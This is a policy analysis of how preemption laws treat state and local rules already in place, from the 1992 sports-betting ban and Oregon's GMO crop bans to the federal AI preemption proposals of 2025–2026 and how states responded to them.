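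On November 15, 1993, with seven weeks left, all twelve casinos tried to avoid the need for a vote by asking the state's Casino Control Commission to rule that the 1976 amendment legalizing casinos already covered sports betting. The commission refused, and the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division upheld its decision on December 9. The court's opinion, *Matter of Petition of Casino Licensees* (1993), quoted the amendment's Assembly sponsor, who had said that it "would not authorize sports betting of any kind" and who by 1993 was chairman of the commission.

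Qualifying was unusually valuable because the ban would have kept nearby states out of the business. Donald DiFrancesco, the Senate president in 1993, later guessed that Atlantic City would have had the Northeast to itself for about 20 years. The earlier model would predict a rush to qualify, but it treats a state as a single decision-maker. In New Jersey, the benefit would have gone mostly to one city and one industry, and the Assembly speaker, who had other priorities, could stop the bill.

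The deadline also helped the opponents. Supporters of a bill that fails can normally bring it back the next year. Here the leagues only had to hold out until the summer of 1993, after which the federal ban applied to the state until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018. A known deadline can therefore make opponents fight harder too. It is hard to judge how often that happens from one state, particularly one that needed a constitutional amendment when most states would have needed only a statute.

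### Oregon's two crop bans

In January 2013, campaigners in Jackson County, in southwestern Oregon, gathered enough signatures for a vote on banning genetically engineered crops. Loew of the Statesman Journal, an Oregon newspaper, reported that activists in Benton, Lane, Josephine and Multnomah counties started similar efforts. In February, state legislators introduced a bill to bar such local rules. It passed the Senate but died in a House committee.

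The idea came back that fall as one of five bills in a "grand bargain" on spending, taxes and education, according to Profita's *Activists Regroup After Ore. Lawmakers' Trump Local Push To Restrict GM Crops* (2013). Both houses passed the bill on October 2, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists October 8 as its effective date.

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 863* (2013) let a county keep a ban that its voters approved on May 20, 2014, more than seven months after the law passed. But the measure also had to have qualified for the ballot by January 31, 2013, eight months before the law passed. Only Jackson County's measure had, so other counties could not race to qualify. Patrino (2013), in *Staff Measure Summary*, told legislators before the vote that the exemption would cover Jackson County's measure. The legislature had in effect exempted the county without naming it, and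 had left the final decision to the county's voters.

The other four counties had some warning from the February bill of what the legislature might do, but campaigners there did not qualify a measure before October. The failure of the first bill may have made the threat look less urgent, and volunteers need months to collect signatures. In Josephine County, campaigners turned in signatures late in 2013, and the county clerk certified the petition on February 18, 2014, according to Ballotpedia's *Josephine County Genetically Modified Organism Ban, Measure 17-58 (May 2014)*. A cutoff on the day the law passed would probably still have saved only Jackson's ban.

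Josephine's campaigners went ahead anyway. They called the vote a "win-win scenario" because even if the state law prevailed, residents would have asserted their right to govern themselves. On May 20, 2014, 58 percent of Josephine County's voters approved the ban, and 66 percent of Jackson County's voters approved theirs. Josephine County decided not to enforce its ban until a lawsuit by two sugar beet farmers was over. In May 2016 a judge ruled for the farmers, finding it "impossible to read the two enactments in harmony" (Associated Press, 2016). The state appeals court later upheld the decision (Associated Press, *Oregon appeals court upholds ruling that threw out GMO ban*).

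Josephine County's vote fits the part of the model in which a law has value as a message even if a higher government will displace it. It also shows why a yearly count of laws can mislead, since the count would treat two counties' bans on the crops alike even though one was exempt and the other, passed the same day, clearly was not.

The opponents' committee raised about $929,000 for the two contests and spent most of it in Jackson County. Ballotpedia attributes this to the Jackson campaign's higher profile and better funding. Jackson's ban was also the only one likely to survive, which seems to have given seed companies another reason to concentrate there.

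Alfalfa growers sued Jackson County even though its ban qualified for the exemption, arguing that a different state law, the Right to Farm Act, preempted the ban. A federal judge rejected that argument in May 2015 and noted that the 2013 law had specifically exempted the county's vote, Jefferson Public Radio (2015) reported. The two sides later settled, according to Ballotpedia's *Jackson County Genetically Modified Organism Ban, Measure 15-119 (May 2014)*.

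### Why legislators choose dates that have passed

In 2018, business groups and beverage companies backed a California ballot initiative that would have made it harder for cities and counties to raise any tax. Legislators offered them a 12-year ban on new local taxes on soda and other groceries, and the sponsors withdrew the initiative once the ban passed, according to JD Supra's *Ballot Initiative Withdrawn*. Governor Jerry Brown signed the ban on June 28 to avoid the initiative's consequences, according to Best Best & Krieger's *Ballot Initiative Withdrawn, Leaving Intact Local Authority to Impose Taxes*.

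CDTFA's *Keep Groceries Affordable Act of 2018* (2018), the version of the law that California's tax agency publishes, lets cities keep grocery taxes they had imposed by January 1, 2018, but voids any they imposed between then and June 28. Cities can renew an exempt tax but cannot raise it before the law expires in 2031. If a court upholds a city's new soda tax under the city's constitutional power over municipal affairs, despite the law's ban on new grocery taxes, the state will stop collecting the city's sales taxes.

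Legislators left no clear record of why they chose January 1. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Agenda* (2018), from two days before the signing, summarizes the bill and gives the date but no reason for it. The date may have come from the initiative, which would have invalidated local taxes imposed in 2018 unless they met its new requirements, according to an official summary that the California State Assembly reproduced. Its sponsors may have wanted the same cutoff in the deal that replaced it. Legislators may also have chosen the date because of San Francisco's soda tax, which began on January 1, 2018. The cutoff clearly protected that tax along with the older ones in Berkeley, Oakland and Albany.

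A future date would have undermined the bargain, because cities could have put soda taxes on the November 2018 ballot. The beverage companies would have given up their initiative and still faced a new round of local campaigns, so they had strong reason to insist on a date that cities could no longer meet.

The April 22 cutoff in the 2016 chemicals law is harder to explain, because the statute gives no reason for it. That day was Earth Day, which may be a coincidence. It fell while negotiators were merging the House and Senate bills, and it replaced the August 2015 date in both. The later date spared states that had legislated in the meantime. Because it came before the negotiators published their final text in May, a state could not read the text, rush out a new restriction and have it exempted.

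In Oregon, and probably in California, legislators seem to have decided which laws to spare and then found a date that fit them. The sports-betting cutoffs fit four states in the same way. So a law that a government passes early in the hope of an exemption is unlikely to be among those that legislators already plan to spare. Congress did leave room for newer chemical restrictions, but only because the negotiations took so long.

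### Has anyone measured a rush?

No quantitative study appears to have tested whether states or cities pass laws faster when they expect preemption. Researchers studying state override of local tobacco, minimum wage and plastic bag rules have mostly counted the overriding laws or examined what happened after them. The closest measurement is still List and colleagues' work on landowners who built early to avoid habitat restrictions, but unlike legislators, landowners don't need to win a vote.

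California's 2014 statewide plastic bag law might allow a real test. It let cities and counties keep bans they had adopted before September 1 of that year, and many had adopted one. A researcher could count local bans by month to see whether they clustered while the state bill was advancing, and compare the pattern with similar cities in states that had no such bill.

Individual cases show that a city can move very fast. In 2015 the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted to raise the local minimum wage in steps, reaching $10.10 an hour in 2017. In February 2016 a bill to bar local minimum wages was moving through the state legislature, so on February 23 the council brought the full increase forward to the next day. The governor signed the bill on February 25, and it voided the city's ordinance. The bill had contained no exemption for early action. Council members may have hoped that legislators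 would hesitate to take away a raise that workers already had.

Birmingham needed only a council vote, whereas New Jersey had to amend its constitution and Pennsylvania's cities had to build networks. None of these cases shows how a legislature would respond if it had time to act before the cutoff and needed only to pass an ordinary statute. The table counts notice from the day the preempting law was signed, except for Birmingham, where it counts from the bill's introduction.

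| Case | Type of date | Notice | Governments that acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting in Atlantic City, 1992 | Open window | 14 months | None, and only New Jersey was eligible | The federal ban applied until 2018 |
| Sports betting elsewhere, 1992 | Backdated by a year or more | None | Four states already had betting | They kept what they had |
| Pennsylvania city broadband, 2004 | Open window | 13 months | Little sign of a rush | Existing networks could continue |
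| Internet access taxes, 1998 | Backdated by three weeks | None | Thirteen states and D.C. were taxing access in early 1998 | Six states still did when the exemption ended in 2020 |
| Oregon crop bans, 2013 | Backdated by eight months, with a later vote | None for qualifying | Jackson County before the cutoff, Josephine County after it | Jackson's ban survived preemption and Josephine's did not |
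| California soda taxes, 2018 | Backdated by six months | None | Four cities already had taxes | Cities may keep those taxes but not raise them |
| Toxic chemicals, 2016 | Backdated by two months | None | No count of states that hurried | Earlier state restrictions are exempt |
| Birmingham minimum wage, 2016 | No exemption | About two weeks | One city | The state voided the raise |

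## How have federal AI bills treated state laws already passed?

None of the leading federal AI proposals sets a cutoff date. Most that would override state AI laws would override old and new ones alike, with exceptions based on a law's subject, not its age. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, may treat older laws differently because it bans only "new" obligations, but it does not define the word.

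### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Under it, no state or city could "enforce" any law or rule regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The exceptions included laws of general application and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

Because the moratorium barred enforcement, a state could have kept its existing AI laws and even passed more, but it could not have applied any of them until 2035. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

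The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, made the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband money. States that took a share of $500 million in new funds would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws, so in principle a state could have kept enforcing them by refusing the money. Opponents argued that the wording also put the rest of a $42 billion broadband program at risk.

Shortly before the final vote, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on certain subjects, including children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 protecting performers' voices. The exemption would have covered later laws on these subjects too, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

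Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

That November, House Republican leaders returned to the idea. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, describes their plan to put preemption into the annual defense bill and President Trump's public support for it. In a letter of November 26, Rep. Matsui and other members of Congress opposed any return of a moratorium on the states' ability "to enforce their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The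 final defense bill left preemption out.

### The executive order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed mainly at laws states had already passed. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains.

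An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already displaces the state law, which remains in force until then. But the threat to funding can influence a legislature without a court ruling.

The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The proposal could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other subjects too.

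The White House's legislative framework, published on March 20, 2026, called on Congress to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework. Bloomberg Government names New York, California and Colorado among the states with laws at stake.

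Colorado passed its law in 2024, but it had not taken effect when the framework came out. A clause that saved laws "enacted" by that day would have protected it, but one that saved laws "in effect" would not have.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad AI bill in June 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favored stronger oversight of AI. Bullock reports that Trahan decided to back a bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyberdefense.

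Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The words "continue in effect" clearly extend this ban to existing laws. The same phrase in the pesticide law ended older state rules, and it would have done so in the self-driving car bills.

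The draft defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens from release onward. They would also keep their generally applicable laws and their common law, the judge-made rules under which most people sue over injuries.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts the affected state laws into two groups:

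- The draft would "federalize" three frontier AI laws, which regulate the developers of the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress would make similar requirements national, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.
- It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Voluntary federal standards would take the place of the watermarking rule. Only frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models.

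All five laws had already passed. Trahan's office says AB 2013 has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest companies.

The other state laws at risk are harder to identify. Some commentators argued that the draft would displace only the three frontier AI laws and similar future ones. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts have no firm precedent for it. Trahan's own list also goes beyond the three frontier laws.

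#### A bar that expires with the federal rules

The draft's ban on state laws would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says this would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue".

Unless Congress acted, the draft's main federal safety requirements, including those on transparency and independent audits, would expire on the same day as its ban on state laws. A state that had left its old statute on the books could presumably enforce it again, although a company might argue from the phrase "continue in effect" that the state had to re-enact it.

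In 2003, only industry stood to lose if Congress let credit reporting preemption expire. Under the AI draft, both sides would lose something if Congress deadlocked. Safety advocates would probably still have the stronger position in states with frontier AI laws, because those laws could take over when the federal ones lapsed. States that had never passed such a law would have no replacement.

### What does "new" mean in the FRONTIER Act?

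After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

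Its ban is narrower than the June draft's, covering only developers' disclosures, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents, all concerning catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's training-data law would seem to survive because the summaries it requires have a different purpose. The state's watermarking rule would seem to survive too.

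Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" any requirement on those three subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill has no cutoff date, and a court could read "new" in several ways.

"New" could mean new in time, so that a state may not add obligations after the act passes but may enforce the ones it already has. This is the most natural meaning of the word, and the change from the June draft supports it, because the sponsors added "new" and dropped "continue in effect". On this reading, the bill contains an unstated grandfather clause with the day of enactment as its cutoff, so every state could still add obligations before then and keep enforcing them.

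If "new" means new compared with federal law, a state may enforce an obligation that the federal act also imposes but not an additional one. Existing state laws would survive only where they match the act. A court might ask why Congress, if it meant to set such a ceiling, did not use its usual wording, "in addition to, or different than".

If "new" means new compared with ordinary law, a state could apply its general laws to AI developers but could not create special duties for them, so existing frontier AI laws would be preempted. But the bill already has a separate exception for general laws, so "new" would add little on this reading.

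The sponsors clearly intend to displace existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that section 9 is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives as examples the California, New York and Illinois laws, which had all passed before the sponsors introduced the bill. A court would probably give this summary some weight as evidence of purpose, but it is not part of the bill. A state would be taking a considerable risk if it passed a law now hoping that the word "new" would protect it.

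A federal act that preserved existing state laws might still preempt later changes to them. New York's law, for example, lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some rules. Under the "new in time" reading, a rule the department issued after the federal act would probably count as new if it added to the statute's requirements. The chemicals law, as EPA reads it, leaves states more room to make such changes.

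#### Who would the ban cover?

The bill's federal duties apply to far fewer companies than its ban on state rules does. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "large" frontier developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, has to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending face continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

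The ban protects "artificial intelligence developers", which the bill defines to include any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. A new state law therefore could not require a catastrophic-risk audit of a developer too small for the federal rules. More developers could fall outside those rules over time, because the bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

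Section 9 has no start date of its own, so the ban would presumably begin when the president signed the act. Large developers would have up to a year after that to publish their safety frameworks. If the ban reached existing laws, states could not enforce their own disclosure rules while the federal ones were not yet binding.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to close this gap (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). AVERI wants state laws to stay in force "until their federal replacements are ready", much as the chemicals law lets older state statutes stay in force during an EPA study.

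States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could ask to receive companies' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

### The Senate talks and the November proposals

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a different bill that, like the House bill, would override state AI laws. Stan reports that it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act also provides for emergency orders that could halt a model, so the two chambers agreed at least that some such power was needed.

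Trahan moved away from that approach in November, with revisions that would set a federal floor and keep state laws that count as stronger. An outline from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, would do the same.

A floor of this kind can still cause disputes, because someone has to decide which law is stronger. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal act but less detailed incident reports. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by letting companies comply with the stricter rule on each requirement.

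### Why is there no cutoff date?

| Proposal | State laws already passed | When the bar would end |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable, with some exceptions | After ten years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Unenforceable in states that took the money, except on protected subjects | After five years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force unless a court rules against them | No bar |
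| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Displaced if they specifically regulate model development | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear from the text, though the sponsors mean to displace three | No end date |
| Trahan's revisions and the Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outline, November 2026 | Stronger ones survive | No bar on stronger laws |

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), so a less prominent one may contain a cutoff date.

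The sponsors of the two House bills have not publicly explained why they left out a grandfather clause. Their question-and-answer document, summary and press release do not mention the option. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises a uniform standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The sponsors may have omitted the clause because a 2026 cutoff date would save the laws they most want to replace, including the one in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

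Exempting existing state laws might cost the industry less than the sponsors imply. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical to California's, and says that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. A company that complied with the federal rules would therefore already be doing much of what the exempt states required, though Illinois's audit rule differs more. The cost would also grow with each state that passed a law before the cutoff, unless Congress backdated the cutoff.

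Legislators who want to protect state law may not want a grandfather date either. It would save the three existing frontier laws but leave the other 47 states with none, and if the exemption froze those three laws, their states couldn't strengthen them. For these legislators a federal floor is better on both counts, and the November proposals took that approach.

### The case for one national standard

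Supporters of preemption usually argue first that differing state rules are a burden. The June draft's findings describe AI development as a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness" that needs uniform federal oversight. Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork".

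Few states had laws on catastrophic AI risk when the sponsors introduced the bill. The sponsors' summary names three state statutes as examples, and much of their content overlaps. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction, because other states could write conflicting rules on audits or incident reports, and a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

Bullock makes a different argument for federal law, based on what state governments can do. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the law gives no agency explicit power to define them. The companies pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses.

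California's disclosure law has a similar weakness. According to Bullock, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a bare, general description of its safety practices, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock also wants the federal government to start building expertise now, because doing so could take years and the need may arise suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock cites this as an example of the improvised response that a proper statute would prevent.

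These are strong arguments for a federal law, but Congress could act on them without displacing state laws. For example, a federal agency could license auditors while Illinois kept its own audit requirement. Preemption entered the House bills partly because Obernolte had long wanted it and Trahan accepted it in exchange for federal safety rules.

### The case for state authority

Opponents of preemption point out that states acted while Congress did not. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports on a press conference against the June draft and notes that states have passed laws on child safety, elections, worker safety and surveillance. One speaker called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime". The draft would have left many of those laws alone, because they regulate how people use AI, but the uncertain scope of "specifically regulating"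 strengthened the objection.

The draft also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the draft did too little to counter "dangers of advanced AI".

Bullock, who supports federal regulation, judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. Bullock proposed "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress overrides state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting only if it replaces them with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The act differs from the state rules in which companies it covers and when its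 duties begin, so the exchange is not exactly one to one.

The narrower bill dropped the draft's three-year sunset. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that without one the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". The lack of a sunset matters more in AI than in most fields because the technology changes quickly and Congress can be slow to catch up, as it was on credit freezes. A permanent ceiling would also end the industry's need to return to Congress, as the one in credit reporting did.

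State experiments may also lead to better federal laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state AI bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law and could serve as a model for Congress. Supporters of preemption can cite the same finding, because Congress would no longer need the state laws as a model once it had adopted their approach. They and their opponents disagree mainly about whether Congress could still learn from new state laws after that.

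### A new Congress in January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump will remain president and could veto a bill that leaves state laws in place.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January, including the FRONTIER Act, dies and would have to be reintroduced. Supporters of a strict ceiling therefore have a reason to attach one to must-pass legislation in the last weeks of this Congress. Opponents may only have to hold out until the deadline, as the sports leagues did in New Jersey in 1993. If the FRONTIER Act returns in 2027, its sponsors can decide whether the word "new" protects state laws already passed.

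## How have states responded to the threat of AI preemption?

States have had little reason to race to pass AI laws because there is no federal cutoff date to beat, but most have kept legislating. Legislators introduce more AI bills every year. However, fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the new laws focused more on subjects the White House had said it would leave to the states.

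### Counting AI bills and laws

MultiState, a government relations firm, tracks state bills for its clients and reports yearly totals in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Longterm Wiki gives the tracker's figure for early 2026. A separate count of laws comes from New York University (NYU). *The State of State Technology Policy* (CSMaP, 2024) covers 2024, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues) covers 2025, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) covers 2026 up to July 1.

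| Year | Bills introduced (MultiState) | Laws enacted (MultiState) | Laws enacted (NYU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | No comparable count | No comparable count |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | More than 100 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 159, including 121 by July 1 |
| 2026 | 1,561 by March | No full-year count yet | 109 by July 1 |

MultiState defines AI laws broadly, including those that create study committees, pay for AI lessons in schools, or regulate self-driving cars and facial recognition. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts 144 of the 2025 laws by type. Of these, 67 restrict deepfakes, 22 bind only government agencies, and 27 impose no requirements. Only 28 impose specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

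Other trackers count differently. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states, while NYU found 159 in 46. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect private companies, and found 210, of which about 9 percent became law. Comparing one tracker's total for one year with another's for the next could therefore show a rise or fall that did not happen.

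MultiState's count of state AI bills more than tripled in 2024, before Congress had threatened to preempt state AI laws. The count nearly doubled in 2025, and by March 2026 it was already 29 percent above the total for all of 2025. Some of the 2026 bills may have been introduced in 2025, since 23 states let bills carry over. If states were rushing to act before preemption, the count should have grown faster than its earlier trend, but its growth rate has been falling.

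### Do the counts follow events in Washington?

Most legislatures meet from January to spring, so states pass most of their laws in the first half of the year regardless of what Congress is doing. By July 1, 2025, they had passed about three quarters of that year's AI laws. The House approved its moratorium that May and the Senate removed it on July 1, when most legislatures were finishing or had adjourned. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 came out at the same time of year. Of the main federal events, only Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 came just before a full season of sessions.

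Legislators kept introducing AI bills after the order. By January 13, they had filed more than 150 in 19 states, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). By March 20, the total was over 800 in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), which uses a different tracker. In ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more bills than the year before. But introducing a bill takes little effort, so a threat of preemption should mainly affect which bills pass.

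States had passed 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 a year earlier, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

The legislative calendar explains part of both declines. Four states, including Texas and Nevada, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten missing states. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes five laws from Texas and two from Nevada, whose legislatures both adjourned in June 2025. If NYU counted the same seven, removing them leaves 114 laws in 2025, compared with 109 in 2026. Other states, such as North Carolina and Oregon, hold shorter sessions in even-numbered years. Ten of the states without a new AI law were also still in session on July 1.

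Data center laws offer a rough comparison because the order's plan for a federal law exempted most state rules on computing infrastructure from preemption. States had passed 28 data center laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date a year earlier, while the number of AI laws fell by 12. This is consistent with the threat of preemption modestly deterring AI laws, but public anger over electricity prices was also leading states to pass more data center laws.

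Brennen also looked for the states where the pressure should have been strongest. Among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, about 61 percent of those controlled by Republicans had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those controlled by Democrats. States with more money from the federal broadband program had more to lose from the order, but whether the states with new AI laws had less of this money depends on how California is counted. On July 1, states with new AI laws had an average of $742 million from the program, compared with $921 million for the others. California has since passed AI laws, and counting it with the states that have new laws changes the averages to $874 million and $780 million.

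### States that held back

Virginia is the best-documented case of the threat to broadband funding working. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced lawmakers there to hold back on AI legislation in this year's session. The Commerce Department had by then missed its deadline to list the "onerous" state laws that would put the money at risk. Legislators therefore could not tell which bills were safe, and the uncertainty may have deterred them from more bills than a list would have.

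Virginia still enacted two bills on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The state's most ambitious AI bill had failed before the order existed. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in 2025 over concern that it would dampen innovation, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025).

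In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia abandoned a broad bill on AI and children's safety amid White House pressure and industry opposition, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting. Fiefia then defeated a state senator backed by Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million from AI executives and investors, and now plans to revive the bill.

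The report does not separate the White House's effect from the industry's. The legislature did pass narrower AI bills. One bars health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* (2026).

MultiState reports that the administration pressed Republicans in Florida too. Governor Ron DeSantis, who had just proposed a package of AI rules, answered the order by posting that it "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" (MultiState, 2025).

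Colorado's retreat is harder to attribute to federal pressure. Trump's order singled out the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But before Trump signed the order, legislators had delayed the 2024 law once and Polis had convened a working group to revise it. The law was also due to take effect in June, so legislators had to change it that spring or let the original rules begin.

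Broad AI bills were also failing in other states before the order. By July 2025 every other comprehensive state bill had stalled, been vetoed or lost most of its content, according to Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025). The sponsor of the Texas bill narrowed it in March 2025, two months before the House passed its moratorium. Objections from governors and companies explain these failures better than the threat of preemption does.

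The threat weakened as the administration failed to follow through. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation and that the Justice Department had not acted outside Colorado. Politico found that by September legislators had come to see the order as ineffective. In terms of the earlier model, they had lowered their estimate of p, the chance of a federal override.

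### States that went ahead

Illinois passed its frontier AI law, SB 315, in late May 2026 with almost no opposition from either party. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The timing doesn't suggest that Illinois was racing to act before federal preemption, because the Great American AI Act draft had not yet appeared and Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May.

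New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was still debating the moratorium, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order. Brennen and colleagues write that the push for a moratorium "appears to have kick-started" the RAISE Act and similar efforts in Democratic states. The proposal may have added urgency, but Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced the bill in March 2025, before the moratorium was public. Passing the bill early would not have protected it, since the moratorium would have barred New York from enforcing it. If the moratorium helped the bill, it probably did so by giving legislators something to protest.

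In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, and its sponsor spent the next year building support for SB 53, which became law in September 2025. This September, Newsom signed more AI bills, including one that bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

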